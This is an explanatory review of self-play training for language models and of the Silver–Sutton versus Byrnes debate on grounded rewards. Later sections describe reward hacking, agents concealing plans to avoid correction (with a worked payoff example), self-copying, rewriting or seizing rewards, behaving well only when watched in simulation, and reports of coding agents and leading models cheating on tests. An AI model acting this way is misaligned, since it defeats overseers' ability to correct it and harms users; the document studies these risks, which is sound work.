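The "zero data" claimed for both methods refers only to problems and answers for this stage of training. The starting models had already learned from huge collections of human-written text and code, including a great deal of mathematics. The Challenger can write a competition problem because its model has seen many of them. *Self-Play Only Evolves When Self-Synthetic Pipeline Ensures Learnable Information Gain* (Liu, Qi and colleagues, 2026) describes the pretrained network as the loop's only source of information. Training can make this information easier to use, but a closed loop cannot add a fact that the network never learned.

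Pretraining also affects which problems a model proposes. In *Toward LLM Self-Play Under Data Scarcity*, Yu, Mou and colleagues (2026) had several leading models write 1,000 queries each without any examples, and each model favoured different kinds. The two most varied sets scored 12.0 and 11.1 on an estimate of the number of distinct topics. Drawing on a pool of 175 existing instructions raised the score to 29.1. A small pool of human examples can therefore considerably widen the range of problems a model practises on.

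The gains also depend on the starting model. Absolute Zero raised the average score of the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 by 3.2 points, compared with about 10 for the Coder version of Qwen. R-Zero raised the mathematics score of an 8-billion-parameter model derived from Llama by 2.1 points, compared with 5.1 for a Qwen model of the same size. Random rewards had also helped a Qwen model far more than Llama models, so some of Qwen's improvement may come from drawing out skills it already had.

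### Rewarding a shared mistake

A majority vote works well when a model is usually right and its mistakes are scattered, but if the model keeps making the same mistake, that mistake wins the vote and is accepted as the answer. Huang and colleagues measured how often this happened by sampling 200 questions from each round and treating GPT-4o's answers as correct. The majority answer was right 79 per cent of the time in the first round, 69 per cent in the second and 63 per cent in the third. The votes became less reliable because the questions were getting harder, as intended.

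Performance eventually fell too. The smallest model, with 0.6 billion parameters, peaked after one round, and the 4-billion-parameter model's performance dropped sharply in the fourth. When one network both set and solved the problems, it peaked after the first round, and from the start its majority answers were less accurate than those of separate networks. Huang and colleagues suspect that a model is overconfident about problems it wrote itself.

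In *Survive or Collapse*, Pu, Weng and colleagues (2026) studied a more direct form of this reward, in which each answer's reward is the fraction of answers in its group that agree with it. Suppose a model produces 16 answers, of which 12 share the same error and 4 are right. Each wrong answer gets a reward of 12/16, or 0.75, and each right answer gets 4/16, or 0.25. Group-relative credit is each reward's difference from the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation, so each wrong answer gets +0.58 and each right one −1.73. Training then makes the right answer rarer. Once all 16 answers share the error, each gets the full reward of 1 and a credit of zero, so the reward cannot correct the mistake.

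### Filtering the problems

Researchers have mostly tried to prevent such collapses by improving the reward. Pu and colleagues tested whether it matters more which problems enter training. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base both to write Python programs, as the proposer, and to predict their output, as the solver. The solver's reward was based either on the program's real output or on agreement among the solver's 16 answers. The proposer received a higher reward when the solver failed, as judged against either the real output or the proposer's own prediction of it.

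In some runs, a filter accepted a program only if it ran successfully and gave the same output twice. In the others, the system accepted anything it could parse. The researchers repeated the experiment in a control language with 15 operations on whole numbers. For example, MAX(x, NEG(y)) means the larger of x and −y, which is 5 when x is 3 and y is −5. Every valid expression in this language has exactly one answer, and the model had not seen it in pretraining. The table shows the accuracy of all seven runs in each language.

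| Proposer judged by | Solver rewarded for | Filter | Python | Control language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real output | Real output | On | 0.71 | 0.61 |
| Real output | Agreement | On | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| Its own claim | Agreement | On | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| Real output | Real output | Off | 0.002 | 0.50 |
| Its own claim | Real output | Off | 0.006 | 0.58 |
| Real output | Agreement | Off | 0.002 | 0.38 |
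| Its own claim | Agreement | Off | 0.007 | 0.18 |
| *Before training* | | | 0.14 | 0.53 |

On Python, solvers learned with the filter and collapsed without it under every reward tested. Without the filter, solvers rewarded for agreement settled on shared wrong answers. Within about 200 steps, the gap between their reward and their real accuracy was close to 1, so nearly all their answers agreed and nearly all were wrong. Solvers rewarded for predicting the real output also failed, because the proposer filled the training set with programs that had no stable output. For instance, a program that prints an unordered set of words may list them differently each time, so even a sensible prediction can count as wrong.

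The control language separates these causes because its programs cannot have unstable outputs. In that language, only the agreement-based solvers collapsed, while the other two unfiltered runs stayed near their starting accuracy. The test had 150 problems, so each score has a standard error of about 0.04. The drops to 0.38 and 0.18 are clear, but the gains with the filter, to between 0.60 and 0.63, are less certain.

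When the solver was rewarded for agreement and the Python programs were not filtered, the collapse happened sooner with a proposer judged by the real output. This seems counterintuitive, and Pu and colleagues call it the Grounded Proposer Paradox. They suggest that such a proposer writes cleaner programs, on which the solver's answers converge more easily, whether or not they are right. Both runs ended near zero, so only the speed differed. In the control language, however, the solver ended with a higher score when the proposer was judged by the real output (0.38) than when it was not (0.18). The speed-up may therefore depend on the kind of problem.

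To test how strict the filter has to be, Pu and colleagues ran another set of Python experiments, with agreement as the solver's reward, in which they let through a fixed share of the programs that should have failed. When they let through 5 per cent, accuracy barely changed, but the gap between reward and real accuracy on the training problems rose from 0.16 to 0.44. Accuracy was still 0.651 at 20 per cent, but only 0.004 at 40 per cent. Even at 40 per cent, a broader average that included other kinds of test stayed slightly above its starting value, so a developer who watched only that average would have missed the collapse.

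A model of training on a fixed set of problems would not have predicted this. A filter that accepts every good program and 40 per cent of the bad ones has a J of 0.6, and Rad's formula for noisy checkers predicts that learning will slow but not collapse as long as J is above zero. In self-play, bad problems also influence what the proposer writes next, so errors can build up.

Pu and colleagues conclude that the filter matters more than the reward. That is right for their task, but their filter relies on running the program. Even the runs that rewarded agreement used Python to remove problems without a definite answer. R-Zero has no such outside check and filters questions only by how many answers agree. Removing this filter lowered the 4-billion-parameter model's general reasoning score from 31.1 to 26.7, almost its score before training. But the filter cannot remove a question on which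 six of ten answers share an error.

### Why progress stops

A strict filter prevents collapse but does not keep a model improving. In the run that used the real output for both rewards, the model learned quickly for about 160 steps, then more slowly as it reused old problems, and stopped improving after about 440. Late in training with the strict filter, fewer than 1 per cent of proposals entered the training set, because few were both valid and suitably difficult for the solver. Relaxing the filter by introducing a 5 per cent leak after 150 steps led to an accuracy of 0.48 at step 500, compared with 0.69 for the run that stayed strict.

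New questions may also repeat earlier ones in different words. For example, one problem might give the number of heads and legs among some chickens and rabbits and ask how many there are of each, while another gives the number of vehicles and wheels in a car park with cars and motorcycles. The same pair of equations solves both. R-Zero encourages variety by penalising similar wording, but *R-Diverse* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) found that the Challenger's penalty fell during training while real repetition rose, both within rounds and between them.

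Their remedy is to have a coding model turn each question into a short program, with neutral names in place of the chickens and cars. They then penalise programs that resemble others from the same round or earlier ones. After five rounds, the 4-billion-parameter model averaged 52.6 in mathematics, compared with 49.1 for R-Zero. With three rounds, the new method reached 50.7. A lack of variety therefore explains part of the plateau, but a five-round test cannot show whether the decline is gone or only delayed. The remedy also uses two outside models, one to write the programs and one to compare them.

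A more general explanation is that the loop stops producing anything new for the model to learn. Liu and colleagues measure this by how much a model's predictions improve as it trains on the data. Suppose a model needs 4, 3, 2 and 1 bits to predict four successive passages, and needs 1 bit for each once training is complete. The excess is 3 + 2 + 1 + 0 = 6 bits, which represents structure that the model had to learn. The number of bits stays high throughout for random text and falls almost at once for a single repeated letter, so both have an excess near zero.

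In a small experiment based on Absolute Zero, this quantity fluctuated widely during self-play instead of growing. Liu and colleagues also note that the proposer tends to drift towards trivial programs that return their input unchanged, much like the example Absolute Zero began with. They recommend enlarging the model during training and letting the proposer look for outside material, such as documents about topics where the solver fails. They have not shown that a system with these changes keeps improving, and they acknowledge that the measure is new and not yet widely validated.

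Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Updating Stops Being Learning*, compare each round with the one before. They train a small language model on the previous round's questions and answers, and calculate

gain = average cost of predicting the new round − average cost of predicting the previous round

where the cost is the negative logarithm of the probability that the small model gives each word or part of a word. If it typically gives them a probability of 0.5 in the old round and 0.4 in the new one, the gain is log(0.5/0.4), or 0.22. In a 15-round run of R-Zero, the gain reached zero in round 3, accuracy peaked in round 4, and the decline began in round 9. Wang and colleagues propose stopping when the gain stays below a tenth of its first value for two rounds in a row.

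This could be a useful warning, because it needs no answer key. But the measure does not separate new ideas from nonsense, which is also hard to predict, so a round with more nonsense would also show a gain. A developer would still want to test the model on problems whose answers are known.

The proposer can also exploit its reward, which is a kind of over-optimisation. R-Zero gives the highest reward when half the answers agree, and an ambiguous question can achieve that without being difficult. The answer to "How many whole numbers are there between 1 and 10?" is 8 if the ends do not count and 10 if they do. If the solver gives each answer half the time, the Challenger gets the maximum reward. Absolute Zero avoids this kind of ambiguity by running the program, but it still gives high rewards for tedious calculations that the solver rarely completes without a slip. Pu and colleagues cite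 a similar failure in another self-play system, whose designers responded by adding a third role, a guide that scores problems for relevance.

### Beyond code and mathematics

R-Zero's training questions were all mathematical, so its gains in general reasoning are evidence of transfer. But the tests it improved on had definite answers, and Huang and colleagues say the method would be difficult to apply to creative writing, dialogue or matters of preference.

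Two other systems extend the method beyond code and mathematics, though they still depend on questions with answers that a system can check. *Dr. Zero* (2026) trains agents that answer questions by searching for information, and reports that they match or beat strong agents trained with human supervision. Searching also gives the training loop access to facts that the model did not already contain. For questions about images, *MM-Zero* (2026) adds a coder to the usual two roles. The proposer describes a picture and asks a question about it, the coder writes a program that draws the picture, and the solver answers. The method needs no existing images to start from, and it improved results on a range of visual reasoning tests.

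An AI judge could replace the check for stories and advice, and *J-Zero* (2026) adds one to the Challenger and Solver. But a solver can learn to exploit the judge's mistakes. Yu and colleagues tested nine AI models on 150 comparisons designed to mislead them through length, formatting or a confident tone. The models' average accuracy ranged from 36 to 54 per cent without a written list of criteria, and from 64 to 84 per cent with one. Good criteria make a judge much harder to fool, but over many rounds a solver would still have many chances to exploit a judge that is wrong in a sixth of such cases.

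The wider literature fits this pattern. In *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) surveyed 1,250 papers and found that self-improvement is strongest where a formal checker can verify the result and weakest where a model assesses itself.

### Starting from random weights

All these systems inherit human knowledge from pretraining. Cowsik, Dolev and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data*, also removed that knowledge by starting with two small networks with random weights and training neither on natural data. One network, the generator, writes programs in a minimal language that can in principle express any computation. The programs produce sequences of bytes, the units in which computers store text, images and sound, and the other network, the learner, trains to predict each next byte.

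Cowsik and colleagues reward the generator for sequences that would push the learner's weights further in the direction they have moved over the second half of its training so far. Suppose the learner had only two weights, and recent training had raised the first by 2 and left the second unchanged. Leaving out a scaling step, a sequence that would raise the first weight by 1 would earn a reward of 2, and one that would change only the second would earn nothing. A sequence the learner has already mastered earns little because it would change the weights almost not at all. Random bytes also earn little, because the changes they would cause mostly do not line up with the learner's progress. Rewarding difficulty would have failed, because a program can make its output arbitrarily difficult by adding random bytes.

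The researchers then tested the learner on text, images, speech, music and DNA. Its prediction error fell steadily with the amount of computing, C, following the curve

error = E + A × C^(−α)

where E is a floor that more computing cannot lower. If α were 0.1, for example, ten times as much computing would remove about 21 per cent of the error above the floor. For most kinds of data, α was similar to the values for models that train directly on that kind of data. This means that the error shrank at a similar rate, not that the predictions were as good, since Cowsik and colleagues expect a higher floor for a model that has never seen natural data.

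The learner improved much more slowly when the researchers drew programs at random from the same language instead of using a proposer that adapted. Among 164 million random programs, the only recognisable mathematical sequences were ones that rise by equal steps, whereas self-play had found the Fibonacci sequence (1, 1, 2, 3, 5 and so on) by round 512. Sequences from hand-designed grammars worked better than self-play for text and code, but worse for images, music and speech. Self-play also showed no sign of the early plateau seen in R-Zero. Learners trained from scratch on programs from successively later stages of the generator made steadily better predictions.

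Cowsik and colleagues interpret the transfer as evidence that different kinds of data share general patterns, such as copying, nesting and repetition, which a model can learn from computation alone. The learner also picked up simple tasks when given enough examples, reversing strings almost perfectly and learning to add numbers. But this practice could not teach it facts such as that Paris is in France, because the programs' output doesn't depend on them.

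The experiment still relied on some natural data, because the researchers used the learner's error on text and DNA to choose settings such as the size of the training steps. The networks were also tiny by current standards, with fewer than 25 million parameters. Cowsik and colleagues suggest that the same method might help a model already trained on human text once new text becomes scarce or expensive, but they have not yet tried it.

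## Measured outcomes or human judgement: the dispute over future agents

An agent that acts in the world could learn facts, such as that Paris is in France, that a network practising only on its own programs cannot. David Silver, who led DeepMind's work on AlphaGo, and Richard Sutton, who co-wrote the standard textbook on reinforcement learning, argue that agents should also get their rewards from the world. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), they predict that agents will soon learn mainly from the results of their own actions, and much less from human examples and ratings. The essay is a preprint of a chapter for the MIT Press book *Designing an Intelligence*.

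One of their examples is AlphaProof, a DeepMind program that writes mathematical proofs that a computer can check. It started with about 100,000 proofs written by people, generated another 100 million by trial and error, and reached medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. But a computer can check within moments whether a proof is correct, and there is no such quick, clear test for advice about health or education.

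### Judging before the results are in

When developers train a health assistant by RLHF, an expert typically rates its advice before anyone has followed it. Silver and Sutton call this prejudgement. They say it usually puts "an impenetrable ceiling" on performance, because the agent cannot discover strategies that its raters undervalue.

Suppose an assistant can recommend a familiar exercise plan or an unusual one that works better, and 80 per cent of raters prefer the familiar plan. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the familiar plan gets log 4, or about 1.4, more reward. If the assistant starts out recommending each plan half the time and β, the weight of the KL penalty, is 0.2, it ends up recommending the better plan about once in every 1,000 recommendations. Hiring more raters with the same preference would not help, but measuring people's fitness three months later might.

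Silver and Sutton therefore want grounded rewards, which measure an action's consequences. A health assistant's reward could combine resting heart rate, sleep and activity. A language tutor could be rewarded for its student's exam results, and an agent looking for stronger materials could be rewarded for tensile strength.

Human feedback does limit what an agent can learn, but the limit depends on what raters can recognise, which is often more than they can do themselves. Raters taught Hopper, a simulated robot, to backflip by comparing video clips, without needing to know which torques produce a backflip. Silver and Sutton therefore go too far when they say that agents trained on human data and feedback "cannot go beyond existing human knowledge". Their argument is stronger for cases like AlphaGo Zero's new opening variations, which a professional might have rated poorly at first sight.

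### Tasting the cake

A grounded reward can come from a person if that person has experienced the result. Silver and Sutton's examples include a user's report of how a cake tasted, how tired they felt after exercise or how much their head hurts. An expert's approval of a recipe before anyone bakes the cake is not grounded, because the expert is prejudging the result.

By this definition, some human feedback was already grounded, since a clip of a backflip shows the result itself. The thumbs-up button in ChatGPT is a less clear case. It records a real effect of the reply, the user's reaction, but not whether the advice worked, so a reward can be grounded in a consequence and still measure the wrong one. The thumbs-up signal probably contributed to the flattery in the withdrawn GPT-4o update.

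The choice of consequence matters less if the only aim is to make an agent capable. In *Reward is Enough* (2021), Silver, Singh, Precup and Sutton proposed that intelligence and its abilities could emerge from maximising a reward, because even a simple goal in a complex environment can require many skills. For example, an agent rewarded for a shop's profit might have to learn to forecast demand, negotiate with suppliers and write advertisements. It could acquire all these abilities while cheating the shop's customers. The proposal is about abilities, so it differs from the reward hypothesis, which is about whether a number can express every goal.

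### A reward that users can adjust

Silver and Sutton accept that an agent pursuing one fixed signal would not obviously do what its users want. They suggest having a neural network compute the reward from the agent's interactions with the user and the environment. If the user asks for help getting fitter, the network might combine heart rate, sleep and steps into a reward. The user also reports how satisfied they are, and training adjusts the network in response.

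A simple version of the fitness reward would be

reward = a × (fall in resting heart rate) + b × (extra sleep) + c × (extra steps)

with heart rate in beats per minute, sleep in hours a night and steps in thousands a day. Suppose a, b and c all start at 1. A hard training plan lowers the heart rate by 4 and adds 3,000 steps but costs an hour of sleep, so it scores 4 − 1 + 3 = 6. A gentler plan lowers the heart rate by 2 and adds half an hour of sleep and 2,000 steps, for a score of 4.5. The agent recommends the hard plan, and the user reports being exhausted. If the system then raises b to 3, the hard plan scores 4 and the gentle one 5.5, so the agent changes its advice.

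The agent maximises the measured signals, while the system adjusts the reward to maximise the user's satisfaction. Silver and Sutton call this bi-level optimisation. It is appealing because a little human feedback can direct a lot of learning. For example, a tracker that takes a reading every minute supplies 10,080 readings a week, while the user might answer one question in that time.

Silver and Sutton also see a safety benefit in a reward that can change. In a well-known thought experiment, an AI system told to make paperclips uses up the Earth's resources. They suggest that signs of human concern could change the reward long before that happened, much as people revise the targets they set one another when somebody games them. They say there is no guarantee of perfect alignment, and that agents acting on their own for long periods would give people fewer chances to intervene. The proposal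 is a sketch, with no algorithm or experiment to show that it works.

### The case for human judgement

The 2017 experiments by Christiano, Leike and colleagues predate Silver and Sutton's essay by years, but they support a case against relying on measurements alone. Measured signals are proxies too. Some drugs lower resting heart rate without improving fitness, and a tutor can raise exam results by teaching exam technique. Someone also has to choose among the signals Silver and Sutton list, such as profit, "likes", exam results and energy consumption. That choice is a judgement about what matters, usually made before the results are in.

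People can also reject a result that scores well. Anyone watching the CoastRunners boat circle the lagoon could see that it was not racing, despite its high score. A person comparing clips could have rated the circling lower without first working out a rule to prevent it.

Judging actions in advance helps when mistakes are irreversible. A doctor, for example, can reject a dangerous dose before a patient takes it. It also helps when results are slow or hard to trace. Silver and Sutton suggest that an agent working against global warming could be rewarded according to carbon dioxide levels. But those levels depend on billions of people, so the agent could hardly tell whether its advice had made a difference.

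In *Scalable Agent Alignment via Reward Modeling* (2018), Leike and colleagues at DeepMind set out a research programme for learning from human judgement. They proposed using feedback from users to learn what they want, and reinforcement learning to learn how to achieve it. They assumed that, for many tasks, evaluating an outcome is easier than producing it. Where evaluation is too hard for a person alone, other agents trained in the same way would help. A person judging a new computer chip design, for example, could rely on agents to test its speed, estimate its heat output and look for security flaws.

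This programme is closer to Silver and Sutton's proposal than the word "prejudgement" suggests, because people can use measurements to judge outcomes. Its weakness is that they may accept bad work, as Wen's evaluators often did.

### Byrnes's objections

Steven Byrnes studies how to give reinforcement learning agents goals that are safe for people. In *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, Byrnes (2025) agrees with Silver and Sutton that such agents are the likely future of powerful AI, but expects their plan for steering these agents to fail.

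He begins with the measurements. An agent rewarded for the steps counted by a wearable tracker can earn more reward by taking the tracker from the user and attaching it to a paint shaker. It could increase sleep by drugging the user, and improve exam results by bribing the examiner. It could also force the user to exercise, which would produce real steps.

User feedback does not solve the problem, because the agent can influence it too. In a podcast that Byrnes quotes, Silver suggests that a system could respond to people's distress and happiness, and so change course if it made too many paperclips. Byrnes replies that the agent could get a higher reward by forcing people to give good ratings, or by changing people so that they show less distress.

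He then considers the two-level design, imagining a system that chooses weights for 100 measurements. He argues that if every combination of weights rewards something dangerous, a clever way of choosing among them doesn't help. In the fitness example, a lower weight on steps makes the paint shaker less attractive, but it also makes walking less attractive, and the agent could still manipulate the other two signals.

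Byrnes acknowledges that he may have misread the design, and his version seems narrower than the original. Silver and Sutton's network takes the agent's interactions with the user and the environment as input, so in principle it could learn to recognise a stolen tracker and give no reward for those steps. Byrnes replies that adding a learning system to the reward changes how an agent can exploit it but does not prevent exploitation. The results on over-optimised reward models make this a serious concern, though they do not prove that every such network would fail.

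### When correction stops working

Developers usually correct a bad reward by trial and error. Byrnes expects this to keep working for some time, but argues that it will fail once an agent can plan well enough to treat correction as an obstacle and plan around it, as a person packs a lunch when the cafeteria might be closed.

Suppose a plan that the developers would dislike is worth 10 to the agent if it succeeds. If the agent acts openly, the developers have a 90 per cent chance of stopping it, so the plan is worth 1 on average. If hiding the plan carries a penalty of 1 but reduces that chance to 10 per cent, the plan is worth 0.9 × 10 − 1 = 8. The agent would therefore prefer hiding even if it had no special dislike of correction. Developers might see early warning signs, such as clumsy attempts at concealment, but Byrnes fears that they would train these away and consider the problem solved.

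A correct reward would not be enough either. The agents Byrnes describes choose plans with a value function, a learned prediction of future reward. The real reward arrives only after the agent has acted, and the prediction may be wrong for a plan unlike anything the agent has tried. If the plan is to copy itself to another computer or rewrite its own reward, correcting the prediction afterwards is too late.

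He compares this with people who refuse an addictive drug because they predict that addiction would be bad, even though the drug would be rewarding. Some people with an opioid addiction take naltrexone, a medicine that blocks the effects of opioids, and so in a sense edit their own reward. This is good for the person, but a developer who wrote an agent's reward might not want the agent to edit it.

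### Which premises apply to today's language models?

Byrnes claims that an agent whose behaviour comes almost entirely from reinforcement learning would almost certainly be pretending if it seemed kind. Such an agent can learn what people feel without caring about it, unless its reward makes caring worthwhile in itself, and Byrnes says nobody yet knows how to write such a reward.

Language models are different because pretraining teaches them to produce what people write. They take on human habits of courtesy and cooperation without needing a reason to imitate them. Byrnes therefore regards a language model's apparent kindness as some evidence that it is safe, though he says bad behaviour has increased as developers have used more reinforcement learning.

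Byrnes's argument also assumes algorithms that do not exist yet, which would let an agent make long plans in unfamiliar situations with rare rewards and relatively little data. But his point about exploiting measurements does not depend on how the agent started out, and coding agents built on language models already cheat on their tests. A capable language model might also plan ways to avoid correction, but his confidence that an agent would want to depends largely on the absence of inherited human tendencies.

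He was optimistic about language models in the short term, and predicted in the discussion below his essay that companies would very soon correct the dishonesty of models such as o3. That was too optimistic, since all five leading models in the UK AI Security Institute's July 2026 report had cheated.

Sutton replied to Byrnes on X in April 2025, and Byrnes answered in a thread. Silver and Sutton have since commented on safety more generally. The Shanghai Municipal Government's *AI fear exaggerated* (2025) reports a speech in which Sutton said that certain people and organisations stoke fear of AI and benefit from it. Even if true, this does not answer a technical objection. In WIRED's *The Man Behind AlphaGo Thinks AI Is Taking the Wrong Path* (2026), Silver says that developing agents inside simulations will let researchers see how they treat others, including less intelligent beings. Such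 simulations would reveal crude faults at little risk, but they would reveal less about an agent that could tell it was in a simulation and had a reason to behave well there.

### Is judging easier than doing?

Byrnes agrees that people can often judge results they could not produce. For example, they can tell that an umbrella keeps them dry without knowing how to make one. He imagines an owner who asks an agent to earn a billion dollars and presses a reward button only after checking the bank account, waiting a while and investigating how the agent made the money. This is a grounded human reward in Silver and Sutton's sense. Byrnes thinks it could produce very profitable agents until one became able to seize the button.

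He does not think the button would work for AI safety research. The agent would learn to produce whatever convinced the owner, and specialists have disagreed for years about which arguments in that field are sound. A commenter replied that in many fields checking a solution is still much easier than finding one.

The experiments on raters suggest that both sides can be right, since people judged backflips well but persuasive arguments badly. Waiting for consequences helps if the judge eventually sees them, as with a failed exercise plan. It helps much less if the agent can hide them or if the user never learns what better advice would have achieved.

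### Can people correct a reward in time?

Silver and Sutton say that people can often correct a faulty reward gradually, and Byrnes accepts this for present systems. They disagree about agents that are much better at planning, which no experiment has tested. In the fitness example, correction works only if the user notices the exhaustion and reports it honestly, the harm is reversible, and the agent leaves the user free to complain.

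Silver and Sutton point out that physical experiments take time, which may slow an agent's progress and so leave more time for correction. But this does not apply to actions that take effect quickly, such as copying software.

One cautious option is to keep the limit that human judgement places on agents, which Silver and Sutton want to remove. Byrnes contrasts their essay with MONA, a method from other researchers at DeepMind. With MONA, an agent optimises only short-term results, and an overseer's approval of each step stands in for long-term results. This discourages the agent from carrying out long plans that the overseer doesn't understand. Silver and Sutton hope that agents will discover such plans, while the MONA researchers consider them dangerous. Byrnes thinks both are right, because a strategy that people cannot follow may be better than their own but is also harder to check. He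 considers MONA too limiting for the most capable agents.

I think the case for judging an agent's actions before it takes them is strongest when an action could do lasting harm, even if this means losing some good strategies. There is little reason not to test a cake recipe by baking it.

### What does human text contribute?

Silver and Sutton consider human data useful but limiting. They point out that an agent trained on human reasoning from 5,000 years ago might have explained physics in terms of spirits, and that people corrected such ideas by testing them against the world. Byrnes thinks human text also passes on decent habits that make today's models safer. An agent that learned without it might avoid inherited errors, but it would also lack those habits, and its reward would have to supply a substitute.

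Silver now wants to do without human data. He told WIRED that it is "like a kind of fossil fuel", a shortcut that systems learning for themselves could replace. His London company, Ineffable Intelligence, aims to build a "superlearner". Huang and Lin, who are investors in the company, write in *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence* that this system would discover all its knowledge from experience, with no pretraining.

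Sutton's position is less strict. In *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, a 2026 Sequoia interview, he says that prior knowledge and learning need not conflict in principle. Javed, his former student, does not object to pretraining. Both object to models whose weights stop changing once people start to use them. It is unclear how long a model would keep its human habits if it went on learning from rewards for years, and the answer is important for Byrnes's argument.

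Kahn (2026) reports in *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders," hiring veterans from Google DeepMind* that Ineffable raised $1.1 billion in April at a valuation of $5 billion. The company's recruits include three people who worked with Silver on AlphaStar. Google's cloud business will provide the computing, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *AlphaGo’s David Silver puts his superintelligence bet on Google Cloud*.

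Sutton and Javed founded Oak Lab in July 2026. BetaKit's *AI pioneer Richard Sutton founds new research lab* describes the lab's long-term goal as an agent with a trillion parameters that learns and plans on 20 watts, about the power of a few light bulbs. A more immediate problem is that a network often loses old knowledge when it trains on new examples. Sutton and Javed propose to let each weight change at its own learned rate and to keep adding fresh, randomly initialised units. Sutton hopes for a much better method of continual learning within a couple of years.

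As of September 2026, neither company appeared to have published results testing the 2025 proposal. Oak Lab's stated goals describe how an agent should learn but do not specify what it should be rewarded for.
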